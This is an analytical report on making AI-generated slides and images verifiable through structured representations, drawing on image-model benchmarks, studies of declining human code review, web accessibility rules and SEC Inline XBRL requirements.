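NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, from November, uses the phrase "Pixel as Code" for two different things. For web pages, slides and charts, the code is an ordinary program or document that people can read. For pictures, it is a series of learned visual tokens that a neural network turns into pixels. Each token has one of 196,560 possible values and covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so a slide of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would need about 8,100 tokens.

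These tokens determine the picture, so they would do well on the control test, but a reviewer couldn't find East's revenue among them. So a representation has to be readable as well as determine what the picture shows.

NVIDIA's system can also place generated pictures inside an editable page. Before generating anything, it sets a checklist and a layout that gives each region's position. Before repairing a browser-based page, it identifies whether the problem lies in the plan, a picture, the layout, the code, an interaction or the content, and it leaves unaffected regions unchanged. In one example, it restored all 20 bars of a city-population chart with their values and labels.

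The headline results don't measure how accurate those hybrid pages are. Planning and selection raised the score on GenEval2, a test of how well images match prompts, from 31.7 to 52.6 with the same image generator. The score on WISE, which tests world knowledge in images, rose from 46.3 to 88.6. The clearest evidence that a hybrid improves accuracy still comes from InfoAgent's test, in which the score for required text fell when an image model drew the text.

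In a hybrid results slide, the browser would print the twelve figures over an illustration, for example of a warehouse. After a script has checked the HTML, those figures are as safe as in a slide made entirely of code. The remaining risk is that the illustration contains its own numbers, such as revenue of 4.8 on a screen on the warehouse wall.

OCR is well suited to catching this if the illustrations are meant to have no text. It can scan each picture file before the page covers it with real text, and reject any file in which it finds words or digits. OCR doesn't need to read a painted number correctly, because any number is a fault. This check would miss a decorative bar chart without labels. If the system has the image model paint the slide's real chart, the code protects only the text around it.

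### Specifications for an image model

A system can also write a detailed specification and have an image model generate the whole slide from it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoVis*, built such a system to turn documents into slides. Language models plan the content and write a specification for each slide in JSON, a common format for structured data. The specification lists the blocks of content, their positions and their styles. The image model generates several candidates, and another model picks one.

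A script could compare the figures in that specification with the spreadsheet, as it could for HTML. But the image model uses the specification as a prompt, so all twelve figures in the image could still be wrong. In *IGENBENCH*, about half of Nano Banana Pro's infographics had an error even though the prompts contained the correct data.

More detailed instructions didn't produce better slides in *InfoVis*. The team's model scored 8.00 out of 10 on short requests, 8.08 on detailed descriptions and 7.28 on JSON specifications. GPT-Image-2 scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on each type of instruction. A longer specification sets more requirements that a picture can fail to meet, so the lower JSON score doesn't prove that JSON makes the pictures worse. It does show that an image model can lose some of the precision in a specification.

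Some of the open models in the comparison couldn't process the longest specifications in full, so the software truncated the text. A reviewer who checked the full file might then approve details that the image model never received.

Wang and colleagues scored the text in each picture by using OCR to compare it with the text the instructions required:

$$S = \max\left(10 - 9 \times \frac{\text{character edits needed}}{\text{characters required}},\ 1\right)$$

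The results slide has about 100 required characters, so one wrong digit would lower the score by only 0.09. For each required piece of text, the software finds the closest match anywhere on the slide. If it treats each figure as a separate piece of text, a slide that swapped East's revenue with South's would still score 10. A slide with an invented fifth region would also score 10, because extra text doesn't lower the score. The score is reasonable for ranking image models, but it can't show that a given slide matches its specification.

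A system can write drawing code and still leave the final picture to an image model. In *GenClaw* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent sketches the scene in SVG, HTML or a 3D program, with exact positions and text. An image model then repaints the sketch to add texture and realism. *GenClaw* lists a mismatch between the sketch and the final rendering as one possible cause of failure, along with faulty search results and errors in the sketch itself.

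If the agent sketched the results slide in HTML, a script could confirm all twelve figures in the sketch, but the image model could still change any of them when it repainted the slide. The system could avoid this by having the image model paint only the background and a browser print the figures on top, which would make it a hybrid system.

### Correct plans and wrong pictures

*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a picture departs from the model's own plan, using eight open models that can write text and generate images. Each task requires reasoning, such as working out how many apples remain after several changes and then drawing that number. The model writes out its working, writes a final description of the picture, and then generates the image.

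The researchers varied what the image generation step received. An image judge scored the results, and its verdicts agreed with people's about 92% of the time. The model Bagel gave these results on 500 tasks:

| What Bagel received | Correct images |
|---|---|
| The request | 6.6% |
| The request, its working and its final description | 17.8% |
| Only its final description | 62.6% |
| Only a description that people had verified | 69.6% |

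Bagel's reasoning was correct on 93.4% of the tasks. In the ordinary setting, where the model sees everything, at least four in five of the images that followed correct reasoning were wrong, even assuming that every correct image came from correct reasoning. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have approved nearly all of the images.

Removing the request and the working, while keeping the final description the same, raised accuracy from 17.8% to 62.6%. The picture therefore depended heavily on text that should not have affected it. On tasks that required painting a particular word or phrase, accuracy rose from 11% to 86%. All eight models improved when they received only the final description, by between 7.6 and 44.8 percentage points.

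The length of the text explains little of this. When the researchers repeated Bagel's final description eight times, accuracy fell by only 6 points. More likely, details in the working interfere with the final description. On the results slide, notes that mention last quarter's revenue of 4.8 could lead the model to paint 4.8, even if the final description gives 4.3. A developer can reduce that risk by passing only the checked description to the image model. But even with verified descriptions, about 30% of Bagel's images were wrong.

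The same problem appears in two other benchmarks. In an example from *GIR-Bench* (2025), Bagel painted the right text after researchers gave it the description from its own reasoning as a new prompt. In *PlanViz* (2026), which covers images for planning computer tasks, three of four models wrote meaningful plans in the required JSON format, but none of the four turned them into useful pictures. These are mostly older open models, so the percentages are weak evidence about GPT-Image-2.5.

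### A model that follows its plan

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, later found much closer agreement between plan and picture. Gonuguntla ran a test very similar to the control test on GoT-R1, a model that writes a plan giving each object a name, a colour and a box that marks its position. For "a cat on the left of a dog", a correct plan puts the cat's box to the left of the dog's.

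With unaltered plans, 93.8% of the pictures had the objects arranged as planned. Gonuguntla then swapped the two boxes in each plan without changing the request or the rest of the plan. The share of pictures that matched the original request fell from 75.0% to 47.7%, and in a larger version of the model it fell from 86.3% to 43.3%. Some pictures presumably still matched because the request used a relation such as "next to", which a swap doesn't affect. Swapping the colours in the plan lowered the share of objects with the requested colour from 78.8% to 56.1%. Changing the order in which the plan listed the objects, which shouldn't affect the picture, made almost no difference.

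GoT-R1 therefore follows its plan fairly well, but only 75.5% of pictures followed the new boxes after the swap, because the request and the wording of the plan still described the old arrangement. Some pictures contained the same object twice, and one merged a man with a giraffe. A system that edits a figure in a specification should change every mention of it. If the results slide's specification gave East's revenue as 4.5 in the table and 4.3 in a caption, the image model might paint either number in either place.

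Checking the plan is worthwhile for GoT-R1. About one plan in five had the objects in the wrong arrangement, and the model did much worse with "on the right of" (55% correct) than with "on the left of" (98%). Automatically correcting the boxes raised the accuracy of the pictures from 75.0% to 85.7%.

Gonuguntla concludes that apparent gaps between plan and picture in GoT-R1 come mostly from bad plans and poor measurement. That doesn't explain Bagel's gaps, because its plans were usually right, human-verified descriptions added only 7 points, and the same judge scored every condition. The difference between the models more likely comes from training, since GoT-R1's rewards included how well the image matched the plan. The tasks also differed, as GoT-R1 had to place two objects correctly, while Bagel had to produce exact counts and text.

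Even GoT-R1's 93.8% rate would be too low for a slide. If each of twelve figures independently had that chance of matching the plan, all twelve would match only 46% of the time (0.938¹²).

### Structure recovered from a finished image

When only an image exists, OCR or an image-to-code model can produce a structured file from it. That file is at best an accurate description of the image. It doesn't control what the image shows, because editing it leaves the image unchanged.

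Zhang and colleagues' November survey of image-to-code systems lists invented and omitted elements among the field's open problems. Omission is the main problem on dense pages. Image encoders tend to blur small, aligned, repeated elements, such as the numbers in a table, and a part that the software doesn't detect can't appear in its code. Splitting the page into sections and enlarging them helps.

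The software also has to guess at structure that a screenshot doesn't show, such as the containers that group text and buttons, because very different code can produce the same pixels. A recovered file may therefore look identical in a browser and still put a figure in the wrong group. The survey leaves out charts and SVG drawings, so it has no error rates for them.

Both kinds of error can hide a fault in the results slide. Suppose the image model adds a fifth region, "Central", and the recovery software leaves it out. The recovered file then has the correct twelve figures and passes the check. Or suppose the image lacks West's costs, and the software fills the gap with revenue minus profit. The file again matches the spreadsheet, but the slide has an empty cell. Any of the twelve figures could also be wrong in the picture and still pass the check if the software happened to misread it as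 the correct one.

*CRAFTER* (2026) uses a specification to generate a scientific figure as an image, and its companion tool, CraftEditor, turns the image into editable SVG. When a language model writes the SVG in one attempt, the layout, arrow ends or labels routinely fail to match the image. CraftEditor therefore picks the better of two drafts and compares its rendering with the image for up to four rounds. A vision-language model judges the overall match, while fixed checks look for overflowing text, misplaced arrows, overlaps and missing parts. Three vision-language models rated the results above those of competing converters.

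Recovered code is more useful if it replaces the image. Suppose the software recovers 4.8 for East's revenue, but the spreadsheet has 4.3. A script can find the error, correct the code and have a browser draw a new slide. The code then determines what the slide shows, so it no longer matters whether the image model drew 4.8 or the software misread the image. If the organization keeps delivering the old image, correcting the file makes matters worse, because the file no longer matches the slide people see.

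### Comparing the description with the picture

Checking a slide's specification can give false assurance because it doesn't test whether the picture is correct. Suppose an organization makes 1,000 slides from specifications, a script confirms that every specification is correct, and the image model makes an error in 100 of the slides. If the organization approves slides based on their specifications alone, it will approve all 100 with errors. The check may even do harm if reviewers see a detailed, verified specification and decide they don't need to look closely at the picture.

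To find these errors, the overseer has to compare the description with the finished picture. For HTML, the overseer can render the file again and subtract one picture from the other, as with hidden content. This also works for hybrids if the organization keeps the generated illustrations, because the browser only has to place the same files on the page again.

For a painted slide, software can transcribe the picture without seeing the description, and a script can then compare the two lists:

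```
east-revenue      description: 4.3     picture: 4.8
central-revenue   description: none    picture: 2.1
```

The script has to check for differences in both directions. Checking the description against the picture finds missing or altered figures, such as the 4.8, while checking the picture against the description finds additions, such as the Central region, which the text score in *InfoVis* would not count. Each difference means that either the picture is wrong or the software misread it, and a person can tell which by looking at one spot on the slide. An empty list is less conclusive, because the software may have reported the expected text instead of what the picture shows.

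Gonuguntla's experiment shows that the comparison itself needs testing. After the box swap, an object detector correctly found that far fewer pictures matched the request. But the average score from BLIP-VQA, an older image judge that answered questions such as whether the cat was on the left, rose from 61.8% to 68.1%. On a sample of 240 pictures, the detector agreed with most human raters 81% of the time, and BLIP-VQA only 57%. Reliance on that kind of judge was part of the reason an earlier version of the project found that replacing a model's plan made its pictures worse.

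An organization can run the same kind of test by planting errors. It renders slides from HTML with one digit changed, pairs them with the correct descriptions, and counts how many mismatches the software reports. If the software catches all n planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence, or below about 1% if n is 300. Digits in generated images can be smudged or malformed in ways that browser-rendered digits never are, so the test should also include errors that people have found in real generated slides.

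## Should AI labs require structured representations?

No major AI lab, technical standard or law appears to require AI systems to keep a structured representation behind the images they deliver. The EU's marking rules cover only whether AI made the image. Anthropic's Claude already makes slides through code, but that is a product choice the company could change.

The closest existing legal requirements apply to whoever publishes a document, regardless of the tool used to make it. The US Justice Department has adopted a web accessibility standard that restricts pictures of text, and larger state and local governments must comply from April 2027. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, requires companies to tag the numbers in their reports so that software can read them. A county that publishes an AI-generated picture of a table could break the accessibility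 rule, but the lab that supplied the image model would not.

### Four possible requirements

A lab could require structured representations for its own products, or a government could require them of all labs. Either would have to choose which deliverables the requirement covers.

| Structure required for | Results slide | Photograph of a warehouse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every visual deliverable | Yes | Yes | A photograph has few parts worth naming |
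| Anything carrying text or data | Yes | No | Someone must decide which text counts |
| Anything above a level of stakes | If investors rely on it, for example | Rarely | The AI may not know how people will use the slide |
| Anything for which the user requests it | If the user asks | If the user asks | The person who relies on the slide may not have ordered it |

The last option is close to current practice, since users of many AI products can already ask for HTML or a spreadsheet. It is the least burdensome option, but it doesn't help a colleague who receives the finished picture by email and has to decide whether to trust the 4.3 it shows.

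A rule that requires structure only for high-stakes output can miss output whose stakes rise later. A slide made for a team meeting may end up in a presentation to investors, and by then only the image may exist. Recovering the structure from the image brings back all the errors that come from reading an image. It makes more sense for the AI to keep the structure from the start and for people to check it more thoroughly when the stakes are higher.

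Any of these requirements would also have to define "structure". NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 1.4.5*, which explains the web rule on pictures of text, classifies letters as pictures if they are drawn as SVG outlines or on an HTML canvas. A lab would need a similar definition, because a script has no number to compare if an SVG file stores the 4.3 as three shapes. For the results slide, a reasonable minimum would be real text in a table with named cells, the spreadsheet address of each figure, and a picture that passes the control test, so that changing the file changes the slide.

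### Who argues for code, and where they stop

In June, the investment firm a16z published one of the fullest arguments for code, Yoko Li's *The Next Frontier of Visual AI Is Code* (2026). Li gives the example of a generated logo with one wrong curve. The user can edit the curve itself if the logo is an SVG, but with a raster image they have to mask and repaint the area, generate the whole logo again or redraw the curve by hand.

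Li mainly argues that an AI can correct its own work more precisely when it writes code. The model can render the code, see what went wrong and change the line that caused it. An image model given more computing time mostly produces more pictures to choose from. Li accepts that searching through many candidates improves image models too, but a score that ranks one picture above another doesn't identify which part to fix.

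a16z has a commercial interest in this argument, because it invests in technology companies, and Li ends by inviting people who are building such tools to get in touch. Li also goes too far in claiming that every round improves the underlying file. As the INFOEDIT tests showed, a code edit can also damage other parts of the page.

Li writes mainly about designers, but editable files help overseers for similar reasons. If next quarter's results slide uses the same template, script and cell addresses, checking its twelve new figures takes almost no extra work.

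Li and Willison both prefer code for diagrams and posters, but neither proposes requiring it. Both accept that image models are still better for photorealistic pictures, and Li expects most useful workflows to combine the two methods. Greptile, which sells code-review software, sponsors Willison's blog, though the post is about illustration.

That concession is a good reason to reject a requirement that covers every visual deliverable. A structured description of a warehouse photograph could list the shelves, the boxes and a forklift but would leave out most of what a viewer sees, and there is usually no spreadsheet to compare it with. The objection is much weaker against a rule for text and data, because a browser can display the twelve figures on top of a photograph. The rule would need to cover only text and numbers that readers are meant to rely on, because some lettering, such as the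 sign on a painted shop front, is part of the picture.

Appearance is a harder issue, because code-drawn pictures got lower ratings for it in *GenOlympiad*, and a sales team might reasonably prefer the more attractive slide. Willison's experience suggests that the gap is closing, and hybrids avoid much of it. A requirement could also make an exception where code can't achieve the intended look, but the lab itself would be deciding when the exception applies.

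### A rule for comparing costs

Whether structure is worth the trouble depends on how long a check takes and how much harm an error would do. A simple rule adds the two:

$$\text{cost} = w\,t + e\,(1-c)\,h$$

Here w is the cost of a reviewer's time per minute, t is the minutes spent checking, e is the chance that the slide contains an error, c is the share of errors the check catches, and h is the harm if someone relies on a wrong slide. The product e(1 − c) is the chance of a missed error.

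These numbers are invented for illustration. A reviewer's time costs one dollar a minute, and 5% of slides contain an error in either format. For the HTML version, the reviewer spends ten minutes preparing and testing a script and one minute looking at the layout, and catches 98% of errors. For the image version, the reviewer spends four minutes comparing the slide with the spreadsheet and catches 80%.

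| Version and check | Checking (dollars) | Chance of a missed error | Total if an error costs 100 dollars | Total if an error costs 10,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML, script for one slide | 11.00 | 0.1% | 11.10 | 21.00 |
| HTML, script shared by 100 slides | 1.10 | 0.1% | 1.20 | 11.10 |
| Image, read by a person | 4.00 | 1% | 5.00 | 104.00 |
| Either version, unchecked | 0 | 5% | 5.00 | 500.00 |

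For a single slide where little is at stake, the image is cheaper. The two versions cost the same when

$$11 + 0.001\,h = 4 + 0.01\,h, \qquad h \approx 780 \text{ dollars}$$

Above that level of harm, the HTML version is cheaper even if nobody uses the script again, and when 100 slides share the script, it is cheaper at any level of harm. These results favour structure for important slides and for slides an organization makes in large numbers, but they depend on the assumptions. The threshold would fall if an AI could write a reliable script in a few seconds, and it would rise if image models made fewer errors than code. Nano Banana Pro's record suggests that the 5% assumed for images may be too low, though its infographics were more complicated than a table of twelve figures.

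Under the same rule, an organization would sometimes be right to do nothing. If an error costs 100 dollars, spending four dollars to read the image prevents four dollars of expected harm, so the check only breaks even.

An organization that applies the rule will probably count only the harm it suffers itself. Suppose a wrong revenue figure costs the company 500 dollars in corrections and costs its investors 50,000 dollars. The company would choose the image for a single slide, even though the company and its investors combined would be better off with the HTML. This is the usual economic argument for a requirement. It applies to slides that outsiders rely on, but gives little reason to regulate slides that stay inside one team.

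### When nobody reads the code

In the table, an unchecked HTML slide costs as much as an unchecked image. Software development offers evidence on how likely readable files are to go unchecked, because programmers have worked with such files and organized review for decades. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the shared code.

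The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
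| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more code in total, but the number of pull requests with no human review grew roughly ninefold, if the percentages and the growth in volume cover about the same period. People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, the same share as before.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. This gives limited support to the argument that readable files make it safe to hand much of the reviewing to software, because the study's measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A developer also has to notice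 a fault before undoing it, so faults may take longer to appear in the data when fewer people read the code.

The study shows that people can stop reading files even when the files are readable. It has no comparison with images, so it can't show how the same company would have coped with thousands of pictures. The company was also an unusually favourable case for AI, with no spending limits on its coding tools.

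Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in human review at leading open-source AI projects. The number of human review comments per line fell while these projects produced more code, and the rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. The paper also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

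Bodkin and colleagues want labs to hold comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research work and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they must stop work on it, and on any release that depends on it, until they can. For a results slide, the auditor might ask why East's revenue comes from cell B4 and what that cell includes. The data show that review comments have declined, but not whether audits would help. Bodkin and colleagues base their case for audits partly on a 1996 experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision.

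A lab could rely less on human readers by having its slide tool compare the twelve cells with the spreadsheet on every export and attach the result. This comparison is exact, whereas AI reviewers, which did most of the automated review in He and colleagues' study, can miss things. A person would still have to notice if the spreadsheet covered the wrong quarter.

### The web's rule against pictures of text

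The closest precedent for a rule about text in images comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the standards body W3C maintains. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.5 Images of Text (Level AA)* explains that web authors should use real text instead of an image of text if the page's technology can achieve the intended look that way. People with low vision or reading difficulties can then change the text's size, colour or spacing, which they can't do inside an image.

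The rule has exceptions, and an AI lab would need similar ones. Logos, typeface samples and facsimiles of historical letters can remain pictures because their exact appearance is part of the information. The rule also doesn't cover text in a picture with significant other visual content, and W3C gives graphs, screenshots and diagrams as examples. A results slide containing only a table of twelve numbers would probably count as a picture of text, but adding bars might exempt it. A separate criterion calls for a text alternative to pictures, but that can be a short summary. A lab that copied the rule unchanged would therefore exempt many of the charts whose numbers most need checking.

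W3C also allows a picture of text if the page presents the same information as real text. In its example, an employee uploads an event poster to a calendar system that can't display a custom page, then types the poster's wording next to it. This helps people who can't read the poster, but an overseer who relies on the separate text could be misled if it doesn't match the picture. A requirement that accepted separate text would therefore also need to include a check that the two match.

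Monitoring in the UK has led public sector organizations to fix many accessibility problems. Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) reports tests of 1,203 public sector websites and 21 apps between 2022 and 2024. Auditors found problems on nearly all of them, 29,787 in total. Organizations fixed 55.3% of the problems after receiving a report, and 12.4% remained when the auditors tested again. Most of the rest were on pages that no longer existed or belonged to organizations that didn't respond.

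These figures cover every kind of accessibility problem, and the Government Digital Service gives no separate rate for pictures of text. Pictures of text were not among the ten problems that affected the most websites in its quick tests, so at most about a third of those sites had them. They may have missed the top ten because the rule works or because web designers have other reasons to use real text. The quick tests also recorded only pictures with a significant amount of text, and an auditor had to look for them by eye. In the detailed tests, 37% of organizations claimed that full compliance would be disproportionately expensive, as did 57% in the app tests.

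Results elsewhere are mixed. Ireland's average score in simplified reviews rose from 46.1% in 2024 to 55.25% in 2025, according to NDA's *Ireland’s Annual Monitoring Report 2025*, but the share of pages without errors fell from 58.9% to 47.87%. WebAIM, an accessibility organization, found an average of 56.1 detectable errors per home page across the million most popular websites in 2026, up from 51 a year earlier. The web agency Agiledrop points out in *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* that this rise came in the first year of the European Accessibility Act. Many of those sites are outside the EU, so the rise is weak evidence about the law, but it suggests that websites can fail to meet a well-known standard for years even when good tools are available.

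The American rule shows how the difficulty of complying can delay a requirement. In 2024 the Justice Department adopted WCAG for state and local governments, with a first deadline of 24 April 2026. Four days before that date, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed it by a year and gave smaller governments until April 2028. The department concluded that it had overestimated governments' staff and technology. It also found that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale, and that governments were using AI to produce more content that might be inaccessible.

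University associations and the federal office that speaks for small businesses and small governments wanted more time or exemptions because of the expense of complying. The National Federation of the Blind opposed a delay because disabled people would have to wait longer for services they are entitled to use. By June, the department was planning another proposal to reduce the cost of compliance, according to NACo's *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026). NACo represents county governments, which have to pay for compliance, and supports making it cheaper.

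A group of accessibility organizations told the government that even complex technology can be made accessible, especially when its makers plan for accessibility from the outset. The same argument applies to AI labs. A county with thousands of old pictures has to find and rebuild each one, but a lab's slide tool already has the twelve figures when it makes the slide, so keeping them as text should take far less work than recovering them later.

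### Tagged numbers in financial filings

Financial reporting is a better match for the results slide, because the SEC requires structure for the numbers themselves. Companies have had to file reports in XBRL, a format that labels each figure for software, since 2009. In the newer version, Inline XBRL, the label surrounds the number that people read:

```
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:Revenues" contextRef="Q3-East"
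  unitRef="USD" scale="6" decimals="-5">4.3</ix:nonFraction>
```

The tag's name identifies the figure as revenue, its context identifies the period and the region, and its scale of 6 means the 4.3 is in millions. A browser displays only 4.3. The tag doesn't give the spreadsheet cell the figure came from, so a reviewer could compare the figure with other companies' revenue but couldn't trace it to B4.

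Before Inline XBRL, companies filed a readable document and a separate data file. Strategic Finance reported in 2016 that companies had to compare the two before filing, which added to their costs. Two US senators, Mike Crapo and Mark Warner, argued that the SEC had essentially ignored errors in the data files. An AI system that delivers a slide as an image with a separate description would recreate that arrangement. With Inline XBRL, people and software read the same digits, as they do with the HTML slide, which removes one source of disagreement.

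The SEC made the inline format mandatory in 2018. It expected compliance costs to fall over time but accepted they might be higher at first, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *SEC Adopts Mandatory Inline XBRL* (2018). Some companies had been inventing their own tags just to make the data file look like the readable report, which made companies harder to compare. The SEC expected this to happen less once the two were one document.

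The costs were modest for many companies. Accounting Today reported that the median small company in a survey by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional association, paid $2,500 a year, down from $8,000 in 2014. XBRL International's *New study* reports that the average cost fell 45% over three years. The average fell less than the median, so some companies were probably still paying much more. XBRL International promotes the format, and the AICPA's members include people who work with it, so both have an interest in presenting it as affordable. An AI that creates the figures and their tags together should need less labour than a company that tags a finished report, though someone still has to check the tags.

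SEC staff use the data in risk assessment, rulemaking and enforcement, according to Thomson Reuters. Companies can also run free tests for technical errors before they file. This example supports structured files more strongly than the accessibility rule does, because the regulator itself uses the structure to oversee companies.

The tags can still be wrong or missing. Davies' *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data*, from a law firm, describes recurring errors, including wrong signs, which can turn a reported profit into a loss. It also reports that doubts about quality had limited use of the data. According to XBRL International's *Data-quality corner*, one of the most common problems the SEC raises in its letters to companies is that they leave some or all of their data untagged. In January 2022, for example, the SEC reminded SmartMetric to include Inline XBRL in its future filings.

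The SEC has since made some of its checks on tagged filing-fee data stricter. Its filing system used to issue only warnings about certain errors in this data. From 16 March 2026, some of those errors suspend the filing until the company corrects them, according to Toppan Merrill's *SEC fee data issues will now trigger filing suspensions*. Toppan Merrill sells filing services, so it benefits when companies worry about such errors, but the SEC made the change.

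A lab could build the same kind of barrier into a slide tool. The tool would block export of the results slide if any cell lacked a source address or differed from the spreadsheet, though the user could override the block by recording a reason. Those errors are easy to detect automatically. The tool would miss a figure that matches its spreadsheet cell but has the wrong label, such as East's costs under the heading "Revenue", unless it also compared the headings.
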